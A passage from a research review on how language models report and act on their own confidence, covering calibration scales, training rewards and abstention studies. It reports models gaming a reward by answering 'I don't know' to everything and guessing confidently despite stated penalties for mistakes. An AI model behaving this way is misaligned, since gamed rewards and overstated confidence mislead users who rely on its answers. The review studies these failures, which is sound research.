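A model's stated confidence is somewhat informative even on open research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and estimate its probability of success on each. An audit excluded 13, and the model then attempted the other 87. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.71, well above chance. This is a harder test than ranking a mixture of easy and hopeless problems, because the model had already left out every problem it thought it was unlikely to solve.

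### A scale with fewer numbers

When models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, they use only a small part of the scale. Dai and Wang tested six models and found that each one's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 in 68% of cases, and was right in 79% of those. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, which it gave in 42% of cases, and it was right in 85% of those.

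The models' ratings seem to depend more on which numbers are round than on where they fall on the scale. When Dai and Wang asked for ratings from 60 to 100, the ratings clustered even closer to the top of the range. With an unusual range of 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave ratings well outside the range 21% of the time.

A scale from 0 to 20 gave a higher M-ratio than the usual scale for all six models and for a seventh, Llama-3-8B, with gains between 0.03 and 0.08. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79. A scale from 0 to 5 did worst on meta-d′, probably because it is too coarse. For GPT-5.2, the advantage of the 0–20 scale stayed the same with different prompts and levels of sampling randomness.

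Dai and Wang calculate d′ from confidence instead of from the answers, the same flaw that led Cacioli to withdraw his M-ratios. The survey by Liu and colleagues contrasts Dai and Wang's M-ratios with values of 0.85 to 1.05 for token probabilities, but that range matches the figures Cacioli withdrew, so the comparison is weak evidence about which source of confidence is better.

Meta-d′ also rose on the 0–20 scale, from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2. But Dai and Wang calculate it by dividing the ratings into high and low at a fixed cut-off, such as 90% of the scale. A new scale can move a common rating from one side of the cut-off to the other without making the model any better at ranking its answers. AUROC needs no cut-off, so comparing the scales by AUROC would be more convincing. Still, a 0–20 scale is easy to try, and the advice to look at the distribution of ratings before calculating anything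 from them is sound.

### Asking about effort instead of confidence

Researchers can also ask a model about something other than its confidence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks, including coding, mathematics, translation and reading emotions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other qualities from psychological research on how people appraise situations. Three concerned competence: the effort the task took, the model's understanding of it and its ability to do it. The others were pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to its goals.

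Effort and ability usually predicted mistakes better than confidence did, while the last three ratings added little. For a typical model, the best single rating had an AUROC 0.07 to 0.10 higher than confidence. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because Bhattacharyya and colleagues picked each model's best rating after seeing the results, and the highest of seven noisy scores tends to exceed any one chosen in advance. But effort and ability scored highest too often for chance alone to explain it.

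Effort worked best on reasoning tasks. For recalling facts, confidence and ability were more often the best predictors, which makes sense because retrieving a wrong date doesn't necessarily take more work than retrieving the right one. Asking about effort would therefore probably not help with the Clara Schumann question.

It is less clear why effort works better. Steyvers and Peters note that people who rate replies during training tend to prefer ones that express no uncertainty, which could inflate confidence ratings without affecting effort ratings. Effort ratings might also just identify the harder tasks in the mixture, without distinguishing right from wrong answers within a task. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that effort still predicted mistakes after they controlled for outside ratings of difficulty and for the length of the prompt and reply, which partly rules this out.

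The claim that effort ratings are also better calibrated is harder to interpret, because their calibration depends on how one converts them into probabilities. A rating of 3 out of 10, for example, is not a 70% chance of success.

A plain average of all seven ratings predicted mistakes less well than the confidence rating alone. Classifiers trained on the seven ratings did better, and the best kind raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 on average, but training them requires answers already marked right or wrong.

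### Doubt about a single step

*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoMeco, a test of how well a model's internal signals identify doubtful steps in a long solution. The model solves a mathematics problem in numbered steps, and software scores each step using a signal such as the entropy of the token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. A separate model that specialises in judging mathematics then labels each step right or wrong, and AUROC measures how well the scores match the labels. This needs no human marking, but any mistakes by the judge affect the results.

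The signals were weak, especially on hard problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, entropy had an AUROC of 0.61 on school arithmetic and 0.53 on university-level and olympiad problems.

Ma and colleagues tried to improve the scores with a method called MIRA. Working backwards from the last step, it adds to each earlier step's score a fraction of the next step's adjusted score. With scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 and a fraction of one half, the last step stays at 0.2, the middle one becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and the first becomes 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15. MIRA then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1 within each solution.

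MIRA raised AUROC in 37 of 54 combinations of model, dataset and signal. With Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems, the AUROC of entropy rose from 0.53 to 0.65. With Llama-3-8B on school arithmetic, however, AUROC fell for all six signals.

Some of the gain may come from the length of the solutions rather than the model's uncertainty. Because the scores in each solution add up to 1, they average 0.25 in a solution with four steps and 0.1 in one with ten. If longer solutions contain a higher share of wrong steps, as seems likely, the rescaling alone would improve AUROC. Comparing MIRA with a score that depends only on the number of steps would show whether this explains part of the gain.

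The signals were also poor at choosing among complete solutions. Ma and colleagues sampled six solutions per problem and kept the one with the highest average score. On school arithmetic and competition problems, a majority vote among the six beat every signal for all three models, with or without MIRA. Qwen2.5-7B got 86.8% of the arithmetic problems right with voting but at most 75.6% with a signal. On the hardest problems, its best signal beat the vote by four questions out of 272. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and none was a reasoning model, so current systems may give clearer signals.

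### Wording that matches the model's uncertainty

Chatbot users usually see confidence expressed in phrases such as "it was probably 1892" rather than percentages. The phrase may not match how often such answers are right, which is a failure of calibration. It also may not match the model's own uncertainty, which Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) call a failure of faithful calibration in *MetaFaith*.

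If a model wrongly answers 1892 in all ten samples, the sentence "It was certainly 1892" is false but faithful, because the model has no detectable doubt. If only four of the ten samples give 1892, the same sentence is unfaithful, even if 1892 were the right year.

Liu and colleagues measure faithfulness one claim at a time. They draw 20 more samples from the model and use the share that support the claim as the model's confidence in it. Another language model rates how decisive the wording is, also from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the difference between confidence and decisiveness, so a claim worded with complete certainty (1) but supported by 40% of the samples scores 0.4. They average the scores so that each level of confidence counts equally. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5 if its confidence covers the whole range.

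Without special instructions, the 16 models came close to this, averaging between 0.36 and 0.54 over ten datasets, and they often expressed no uncertainty at all. Simply asking them to express uncertainty where appropriate helped somewhat, and the exact wording of the request made little difference.

Larger gains came from system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. These prompts tell the model that it has high metacognitive sensitivity, meaning that it is good at telling when it is likely to be right, and give examples of hedging phrases. To find out whether the description of metacognition mattered, Liu and colleagues also tested prompts that kept the advice on hedging but left the description out. The ranges in the table come from using two different models to write the prompts:

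| Model (on factual questions) | Simple request | Hedging advice only | Hedging advice and metacognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

Most of the improvement came from the advice on hedging. Telling the model that it has good metacognition added another 0.03 to 0.07. The effect was consistent across the four models, and the prompts largely preserved accuracy over the full set of datasets.

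A model can score high even if its wording doesn't follow its uncertainty. By the same formula, a model that worded every claim as if it were 50% sure would score 0.75, because its wording would be off by 0.25 on average. None of the models in the table scored higher than that. The prompts may therefore have made the models hedge more in general, without making them hedge more on the claims they were less sure of.

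We could distinguish the two by checking whether the wording becomes more decisive as confidence rises. With the simpler prompts, it mostly didn't. Across datasets, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence was between −0.22 and 0.23 for 14 of the 16 models. Human raters preferred the replies written with the metacognitive prompts 83% of the time, but a reader of a single reply can't tell how often the model would have contradicted it.

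## Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Developers can correct a model's stated confidence by adjusting the numbers afterwards or by training the model to produce better ones. Adjusting the numbers takes little compute and can make them accurate on average. But to better separate right answers from wrong ones, the model has to use more information about each answer, and several recent studies have tried to train models to do this.

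### Rescaling the numbers afterwards

Temperature scaling adjusts every confidence level with a single number, the temperature T. In the simplest case, software converts a confidence level to log-odds (the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), divides by T and converts back. A confidence of 95% has log-odds of 2.94. Dividing by T = 2 gives 1.47, which converts back to 81%. The same T lowers a confidence of 60% to 55%. Developers choose the T whose adjusted confidence levels best fit the model's results on questions with known answers.

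A temperature above 1 moves every confidence level towards 50%, which helps if the model is overconfident. But dividing values by the same positive number preserves their order, so an answer at 95% still ranks above one at 60%, and AUROC stays the same. When questions have more than two options, rescaling can change how some questions rank against each other, but one number fitted to the whole set contains no information about which answers are wrong.

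Temperature scaling can also leave calibration errors. In the earlier example, model B's answers with 60% confidence were right only 23% of the time, and no positive T can bring 60% below 50%, so relabelling would still be needed.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing

Under the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so training favours the guess. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so the model isn't penalised for claiming to be 99% sure.

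A penalty based on the Brier score changes this. If the model states a confidence of q, the penalty is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p. The model therefore gets the lowest average penalty by stating its true chance of being right. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 30% and 0.63 for stating 95%.

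The penalty has to square the difference between confidence and outcome. If it used the absolute difference instead, a model would do best by claiming complete certainty one way or the other, because the average penalty would be p + q(1 − 2p), which is lowest at q = 0 when p is below one half and at q = 1 when p is above one half.

### Adding the penalty to the reward

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) subtract the Brier penalty from the usual reward for a right answer. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)², which is highest, at p², when q equals p. Suppose 1891 has a 50% chance of being the right year for Clara Schumann's last concert and 1892 has a 30% chance. With accurately stated confidence, the average reward is 0.25 for answering 1891 and 0.09 for answering 1892. The reward therefore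 favors giving the likelier answer as well as stating its probability accurately.

The penalty alone would favour a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which has no penalty, over an honest answer at 50%, which has a penalty of 0.25. Damani and colleagues also show that some other scoring rules favour deliberate mistakes even when right answers are rewarded. The logarithmic rule, for example, penalises a right answer by ln(1/q) and a wrong one by ln(1/(1 − q)). Its average penalty is also lowest at q = p, but any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right would earn less than a deliberate mistake with 0% confidence. Giving correctness more weight shrinks this range but never removes it.

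Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from a version of HotpotQA, where each answer combines facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. It learned to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state a confidence level. The table compares this with ordinary training, and with a separate model trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right:

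| | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same, with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

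The new reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. With the ordinary reward, the model seems to have stated close to 100% confidence almost every time, since a model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37.

Much of the improvement on HotpotQA came from lowering confidence on all answers. The Brier score fell from 0.37 with the ordinary reward to 0.21, but a model that always stated 62% confidence would have scored 0.24. The ranking of answers also improved, but the probability that the ordinary model gave to its answer tokens ranked them better on these questions (AUROC 0.72) and takes less compute to obtain. This probability was badly calibrated (ECE 0.36), though rescaling could probably have fixed that. On the other datasets its AUROC was only 0.60, so the trained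 confidence had a clearer advantage there.

The results on mathematics were similar for calibration but weaker for ranking. After training on 15,000 problems, the model had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 under the ordinary reward. Its accuracy was almost the same. The separate classifier ranked answers better than the model's own confidence did (0.78 versus 0.67). Training the model first on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1 closed this gap but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

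Damani and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could replace the new reward. Like staged prompts, asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty did little by itself, reducing ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty reached 0.09 even without writing an analysis.

The trained model can still give inconsistent confidence scores across samples. If it answers 1891 with 70% confidence in one sample and 1892 with 60% in another, the scores add up to 130%, although only one date can be right. Such totals stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets.

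### Predicting agreement from a single answer

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used worked examples instead of rewards. They prepared them in three steps:

1. The model answers each question ten times. Software records the most common answer and the share of samples that agree with it.
2. Software looks up how often answers with that level of agreement are right. Eight out of ten might correspond to an accuracy of only 35% on a set of hard multiple-choice questions.
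3. The model trains on the most common answer, with that accuracy as its confidence. The software adds up to five percentage points of random noise in either direction, so that the model doesn't just learn a few fixed values.

After training, the model needs only one answer to produce an estimate that would otherwise take ten answers. The noise did not measurably change calibration or ranking, but on trivia questions GPT-4.1-mini used 81 different confidence levels with it and 12 without it.

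GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC on new questions from the training datasets rose from 0.53 to 0.76 for school arithmetic and from 0.75 to 0.83 for trivia. Accuracy hardly changed, so the gain can't have come from easier questions or better answers. ECE on arithmetic fell from 0.75 to 0.04, but the model is normally less overconfident than the starting figure suggests, because Steyvers and colleagues had removed many of the questions on which all ten sampled answers agreed, and the model usually gets those right.

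They then tested a second skill, in which the model receives two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. If stating confidence and comparing questions both drew on one internal signal, training either skill should improve the other. The table shows how well GPT-4.1-mini stated its confidence on three kinds of question absent from the training data, with AUROC first and ECE second:

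| Test | Before | Trained to state confidence | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.13 | 0.76 / 0.13 |
| Medicine | 0.71 / 0.23 | 0.75 / 0.18 | 0.69 / 0.27 | 0.79 / 0.15 |
| Law | 0.58 / 0.33 | 0.63 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.15 |

Training the model to state confidence transferred to new subjects, though ranking improved much less than on familiar ones. Calibration got worse on questions about common misconceptions, possibly because the training questions were unusually hard and the model learned to expect too many mistakes.

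Training the model to compare questions did not help it state its confidence. Training it to state confidence slightly reduced how often it picked the question with more agreement among samples. After the same training, it picked the question it had actually got right more often in medicine (0.66 to 0.74) and law (0.70 to 0.74), but less often on misconceptions (0.47 to 0.44).

Training on both skills gave the best ranking in all three subjects. It also improved GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons from 0.67 to 0.73 on average, relative to training on comparisons alone. Llama-3.1-70B stated its confidence better after joint training, but its comparisons got worse (0.69 to 0.66). Joint training probably also used about twice as many examples, which could explain part of the benefit. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists as an open question whether metacognitive skills are general or specific to a task.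 These results suggest that separate skills can come to share something, but not automatically.

Steyvers and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-mini to state the raw agreement, skipping step 2. AUROC stayed about the same, but ECE on the training subjects was between 0.23 and 0.40 instead of 0.04 to 0.08. Agreement among the samples supplied the ranking, and step 2 improved the calibration, as relabelling the numbers afterwards would have done.

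### Selecting models that report what they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, object that a model can become better calibrated without knowing more about itself, for instance by learning to be less confident on difficult topics. They therefore trained models on pairs of questions in separate conversations. One is a trivia question, and the other is a yes-or-no question about whether the model knows the answer.

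Their method uses an evolution strategy. It makes many copies of the model and adds small random changes to each copy's parameters. Each copy answers the pairs of questions and receives a reward. The method then shifts the original model's parameters towards the changes that earned high rewards, and repeats the process.

A copy earns 1 point for a right answer and 1 point for a report that matches the outcome. It gets 2 points for a right answer it said it knew, 1 for a wrong answer it said it did not know, and 0 for a wrong answer it said it knew. When Park and colleagues rewarded only matching reports, the model at first learned to answer "I don't know" to everything. A Brier penalty used alone has the same loophole.

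They measured discrimination with the d′ formula, applied to the shares of right and wrong answers that the model claimed to know. They also calculated AUROC from the probability the model gave to "yes":

| Qwen2.5 model | d′ before | d′ after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
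| 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 50.4% | 60.7% |

The values of d′ after training are similar to those of GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), neither of which had this training. But the smallest model improved less than its rise in d′ from 0.20 to 0.93 suggests. If the confidence levels follow two equally wide bell curves, its initial AUROC of 0.67 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6. Before training, the probability of "yes" already contained information that the model's answers did not reflect. Training seems to have improved both the information and the model's use of it.

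Park and colleagues compared this with a method that trains directly for calibration. On the 3B model, the calibration method reduced ECE from 73% to 2% but raised AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.64, so the model was nearly perfectly calibrated but still poor at spotting mistakes.

They also argue that an evolution strategy suits this problem because ordinary gradients can't pass between separate conversations. But GRPO can train this ability too, and reached a d′ of 0.70 on the 1.5B model and 0.87 on the 3B model. The evolution strategy did better and, on the smaller model, needed less than a quarter of the computation.

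Several further tests checked whether the models had learned a narrow trick:

- **Other trivia.** On three other sets of factual questions, d′ for the 3B model rose from an average of 0.27 to 0.87.
- **Another format.** The researchers combined the two questions into one prompt that allowed "I don't know" as an answer. The 3B model's choice to answer or decline matched whether it was right in 78% of cases, up from 60%.
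- **Other languages.** After training in English, the 1.5B model also improved in Chinese, Korean and Spanish, although it got at most 10% of those questions right.
- **School science.** On questions that require some reasoning, d′ for the 3B model rose only from 0.25 to 0.39.

In the most interesting test, Park and colleagues first trained the 1.5B model on half of a set of questions about fictional events, then trained it to report whether it knew the answers to ordinary trivia questions. Its d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, even though it had never practised reporting whether it knew those answers. The model could not have relied on names familiar from its original training, but it could have recognised the fictional questions it had recently trained on, which are probably the ones it could answer. It may therefore have relied on recognising the question rather than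 checking whether an answer came to mind.

### Rewarding accurate self-judgement

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, pursue faithful calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its own consistency. Their method has six steps:

1. The model answers training questions and scores how well its wording matched its internal confidence. The 1,000 questions with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest become the training set.
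2. The model writes several responses to each question and adds a confidence level to every sentence.
3. Software estimates the model's actual confidence in each sentence from its agreement with other samples.
4. Each response earns a reward, mainly for faithful confidence, but also for accuracy, factual calibration and correct formatting. Software subtracts the group's average reward to find which responses training should reinforce.
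5. The model predicts what share of its confidence levels were faithful. If F is the actual share and P is the prediction, the quality of this self-judgement is Z = 1 − (P − F)².
6. If a response was more faithful than average, software multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by 1 + Z. Among good responses, training therefore favours those that the model judged accurately.

After this training, another model can turn the percentages into phrases such as "it was probably 1892".

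Liu and colleagues trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on ten datasets, including mathematics. On a faithfulness score where 1 is perfect, their method raised Llama-3.1-8B from 0.60 to 0.84, while ordinary reinforcement learning with the same rewards reached 0.77. Qwen3-8B rose from 0.54 to 0.83. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best frontier model in the comparison, scored 0.70 with a prompt designed to improve faithfulness.

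The reported advantage of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from Qwen. After ordinary training, Qwen averaged only 0.51, below the untrained model, even though it scored 0.75 on the training task, so what it learned did not transfer. For Llama, the advantage was 9%.

It is less certain that the self-judgements produced these gains. Suppose three quarters of a response's confidence levels were faithful. A perfect prediction of that share gives a multiplier of 2, but a badly wrong prediction of one quarter still gives 1.75. So step 6 may mostly double the learning signal from faithful responses. Comparing it with a fixed multiplier of about 1.9 would help isolate the effect of self-judgement.

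Liu and colleagues also report that the models got better at predicting their own faithfulness during training. Part of this improvement may be due to the task becoming easier, since a model that is almost always faithful can predict accurately by giving a high score every time.

### Accuracy on familiar questions, consistency elsewhere

To study what this kind of training teaches, Yax and colleagues trained ten small open models, each with a probe, to predict before answering a multiple-choice question how much probability they would give to the correct option. They tested the models on topics absent from the training set. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04, using the untrained models' stated confidence, to 0.73 after training.

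The results behind that average differ by subject. On arithmetic, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated almost perfectly with its accuracy (0.99). On medical questions, they correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Consistency is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads the probability evenly.

The two measures conflict when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose it assigns 95% probability to a wrong option and divides the rest equally among the other three. Its accuracy on that question is less than 2%, but its consistency is 0.82. On medical questions where the model was confidently wrong, the trained model often predicted that it would do well. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy was often close to zero.

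Similarity to the training questions seems to explain the difference. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, which closely resembles the easy addition and harder multiplication in the training set. The medical test used new specialties, such as ophthalmology. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' predictions also followed consistency. Across all the tests, the further a question was from the training data, the more the model's prediction followed consistency instead of accuracy.

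Consistency tracking also appeared before accuracy tracking during training. On science and medicine, the models later learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this ability did not carry over to new topics. Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking "first-person" metacognition because consistency is a property of the model's own beliefs. They compare accuracy tracking to "third-person" knowledge, the kind an observer could gain by watching which questions the model gets right.

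The models had to answer without reasoning, and most had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so larger reasoning models may behave differently. But the result fits the study by Steyvers and colleagues, where the useful information about which answers to trust came from agreement among samples.

### Reading its own state or recognising hard questions

Trained confidence does transfer to new questions, but usually with smaller gains. The table gives averages for subjects or datasets outside the training set:

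| Study | Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Six other datasets | AUROC | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Steyvers and colleagues, confidence only | Misconceptions, medicine, law | AUROC | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Steyvers and colleagues, both skills | Misconceptions, medicine, law | AUROC | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Park and colleagues, 3B model | Three other trivia sets | d′ | 0.27 | 0.87 |
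| Park and colleagues, 3B model | School science | d′ | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Nine other datasets | Faithfulness | 0.54 | 0.83 |

Liu and colleagues' result looks the strongest, but their target, the model's own consistency, is easier to transfer to new subjects. A model has some level of consistency in every subject, but it can't learn how often its consistent answers are right in a subject without seeing its results there.

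None of these studies fully rules out that the models learned to recognise hard questions. Obscure names and long calculations cause mistakes in most models, and such cues can transfer to new subjects and languages just as a model's knowledge of its own state would. Damani and colleagues' separate classifier ranked mathematics answers better than the model's own confidence did, and HotpotQA answers almost as well. On unfamiliar datasets the model's own confidence was clearly better. Damani and colleagues suggest that the model's confidence may benefit from internal information about the solution, but that reasoning about uncertainty or the changing conditions of reinforcement learning could also explain the difference.

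Yax and colleagues' evidence points more directly to the model's own state, because the predictions closely followed its consistency. Their probe could also track consistency from activations halfway through the network, so it wasn't just copying the final answer probabilities. But different models may answer inconsistently on much the same questions, so a stronger test would check whether a model's trained confidence follows its own consistency more closely than it follows that of another model with similar accuracy but different knowledge.

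For a developer, the more pressing limitation is that a model trained to report its consistency will still be confident in a wrong answer it gives every time. A hospital that wants reliable confidence levels would therefore benefit from including marked questions from its own specialties in the training data, and from retesting the model whenever the hospital starts using it in a new specialty.

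## Whether models act on their own uncertainty

Even well-calibrated confidence prevents mistakes only if someone or something acts on it. If no person checks the doubtful answers, the model has to act itself. Abstention is the simplest action to study because researchers can calculate exactly when it is better than answering.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and no answer earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average:

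p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If the penalty for a mistake is 1 point, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If the penalty is 3 points, it should answer only when its confidence exceeds 75%, and at 100 points the threshold is 99%. A model with 50% confidence that Clara Schumann's last concert was in 1891 should guess if there is no penalty for mistakes, but abstain if the penalty is 3 points.

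Model B, the invented example from the discussion of calibration, shows how much the rule can improve a score. It gave 70 answers at 95% confidence, of which 63 were right, and 30 at 60% confidence, of which 7 were right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 3, giving all 100 answers scores 70 − 90 = −20. Withholding the 30 less confident answers scores 63 − 21 = 42.

The rule needs calibrated confidence as well as a good ranking. If a mistake loses 1 point, the threshold is 50%, so model B would also submit the answers it gives 60% confidence, and it would score 40. Only 23% of those answers are right. If its confidence in them were 23%, it would withhold them and score 56.

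Ordinary accuracy scores set c to zero, which makes guessing the best policy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that most popular benchmarks do this. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer mistakes because it often abstained. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, for example that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, which gives the same threshold as a 3-point penalty.

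### Telling a model what a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that all four abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, they all scored worse than a model that never answered, which means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave at the first threshold were right, and fewer than 90% at the second.

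In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 frontier models questions in school arithmetic, medicine and graduate-level science, and told them that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time.

A model that is right 90% of the time gains points on average by answering every question, as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is below 9 points. If the penalty is 100 points, answering every question loses about 9 points per question on average, which the model could avoid by always abstaining.

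The two studies' results may differ because they used different kinds of questions. A model can lack a plausible answer to a question about an obscure fact, but working through an arithmetic problem nearly always produces one. Kalai and colleagues also used somewhat newer models and offered credit for abstaining instead of threatening a penalty.

A more explicit instruction may not help. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering even after a sentence was added telling them to use their stated confidence to decide whether to abstain. The match between their confidence and their decisions hardly changed.

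Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) to look for the cause. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points, although a higher threshold should lead to more abstention. An evaluator who measured only the abstention rate could have mistaken the effect of the wording for caution.

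In another test, Moon supplied the confidence too. The prompt included a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the scoring rule, and the model chose whether to give the answer or abstain. At a probability of 70%, for example, it should give the answer if the threshold is 50% and withhold it if the threshold is 90%. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it perfectly), the models averaged 0.04. The task only requires comparing two numbers, with no self-monitoring, so this is a failure of control. Larger models may well do better.

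Software can make the comparison instead. Moon tried this with P(True), the probability a model gives to its answer being true, after adjusting it on questions with known answers. At a threshold of 50%, this scored better than the "I abstain" line when Moon adjusted it on the test questions themselves. But when Moon adjusted it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, it scored worse than that line at a threshold of 75%. Letting software decide solves the control problem, but the model's confidence still has to be calibrated for unfamiliar questions.

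### Training with a penalty for mistakes

Mohamadi and colleagues propose changing the training reward to 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −c for a wrong answer. They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics with different values of c. The first three columns of figures in the table are percentages that follow from their results, and the last two apply the scoring rule to them, in points per 100 questions:

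| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if a mistake costs 1 | Score if a mistake costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 11 | about 0 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 88 | 6 | 6 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 63 | 3 | 34 | 60 | 35 |

Training with a penalty of 1 nearly halved the mistakes and lowered accuracy by only one point. The more cautious model is the best of the three when the penalty for a mistake is 10 points and the worst when it is 1. Before training, a developer therefore has to know roughly how heavily mistakes should be penalized. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model to adapt to the penalty stated in the prompt. It adjusted in the right direction, but only weakly.

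Too large a penalty can stop a model from choosing when to abstain. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 60% of hard puzzles and 10% of easy ones. This selectivity is useful, but it doesn't show that the model was monitoring its own state, since it could have learned which puzzles look hard.

### Two games that never ask for confidence

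Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tried to separate these two possibilities with games based on research with animals, which can't report how sure they are. He first recorded how models released between early 2024 and August 2025 answered scientific and factual questions in an ordinary test, then used the same questions in the games.

In the Delegate Game, the model first sees how a simulated teammate does on Ackerman's 50 practice questions. It then either answers each new question or lets the teammate answer, with the goal of getting as many right as possible between them. A model that can predict which questions it will get right should answer those it got right in the earlier test and delegate the others.

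A model could also do fairly well by delegating every question that looks difficult. Ackerman therefore controlled for the topic, human ratings of difficulty where available, the length of the question and its share of non-alphabetic characters. For models with accessible token probabilities, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. He reported the remaining link between a model's choices and its earlier results as a partial correlation, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link.

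Many models had correlations reliably above zero, but the highest was about 0.3, and few models succeeded on all four question sets. Whether a model answered correctly earlier is a crude measure of what it could detect about itself, because it can guess correctly or be confidently wrong. When Ackerman used the spread of the model's earlier token probabilities instead, the best correlation was nearly 0.5. Newer models tended to do better on both measures.

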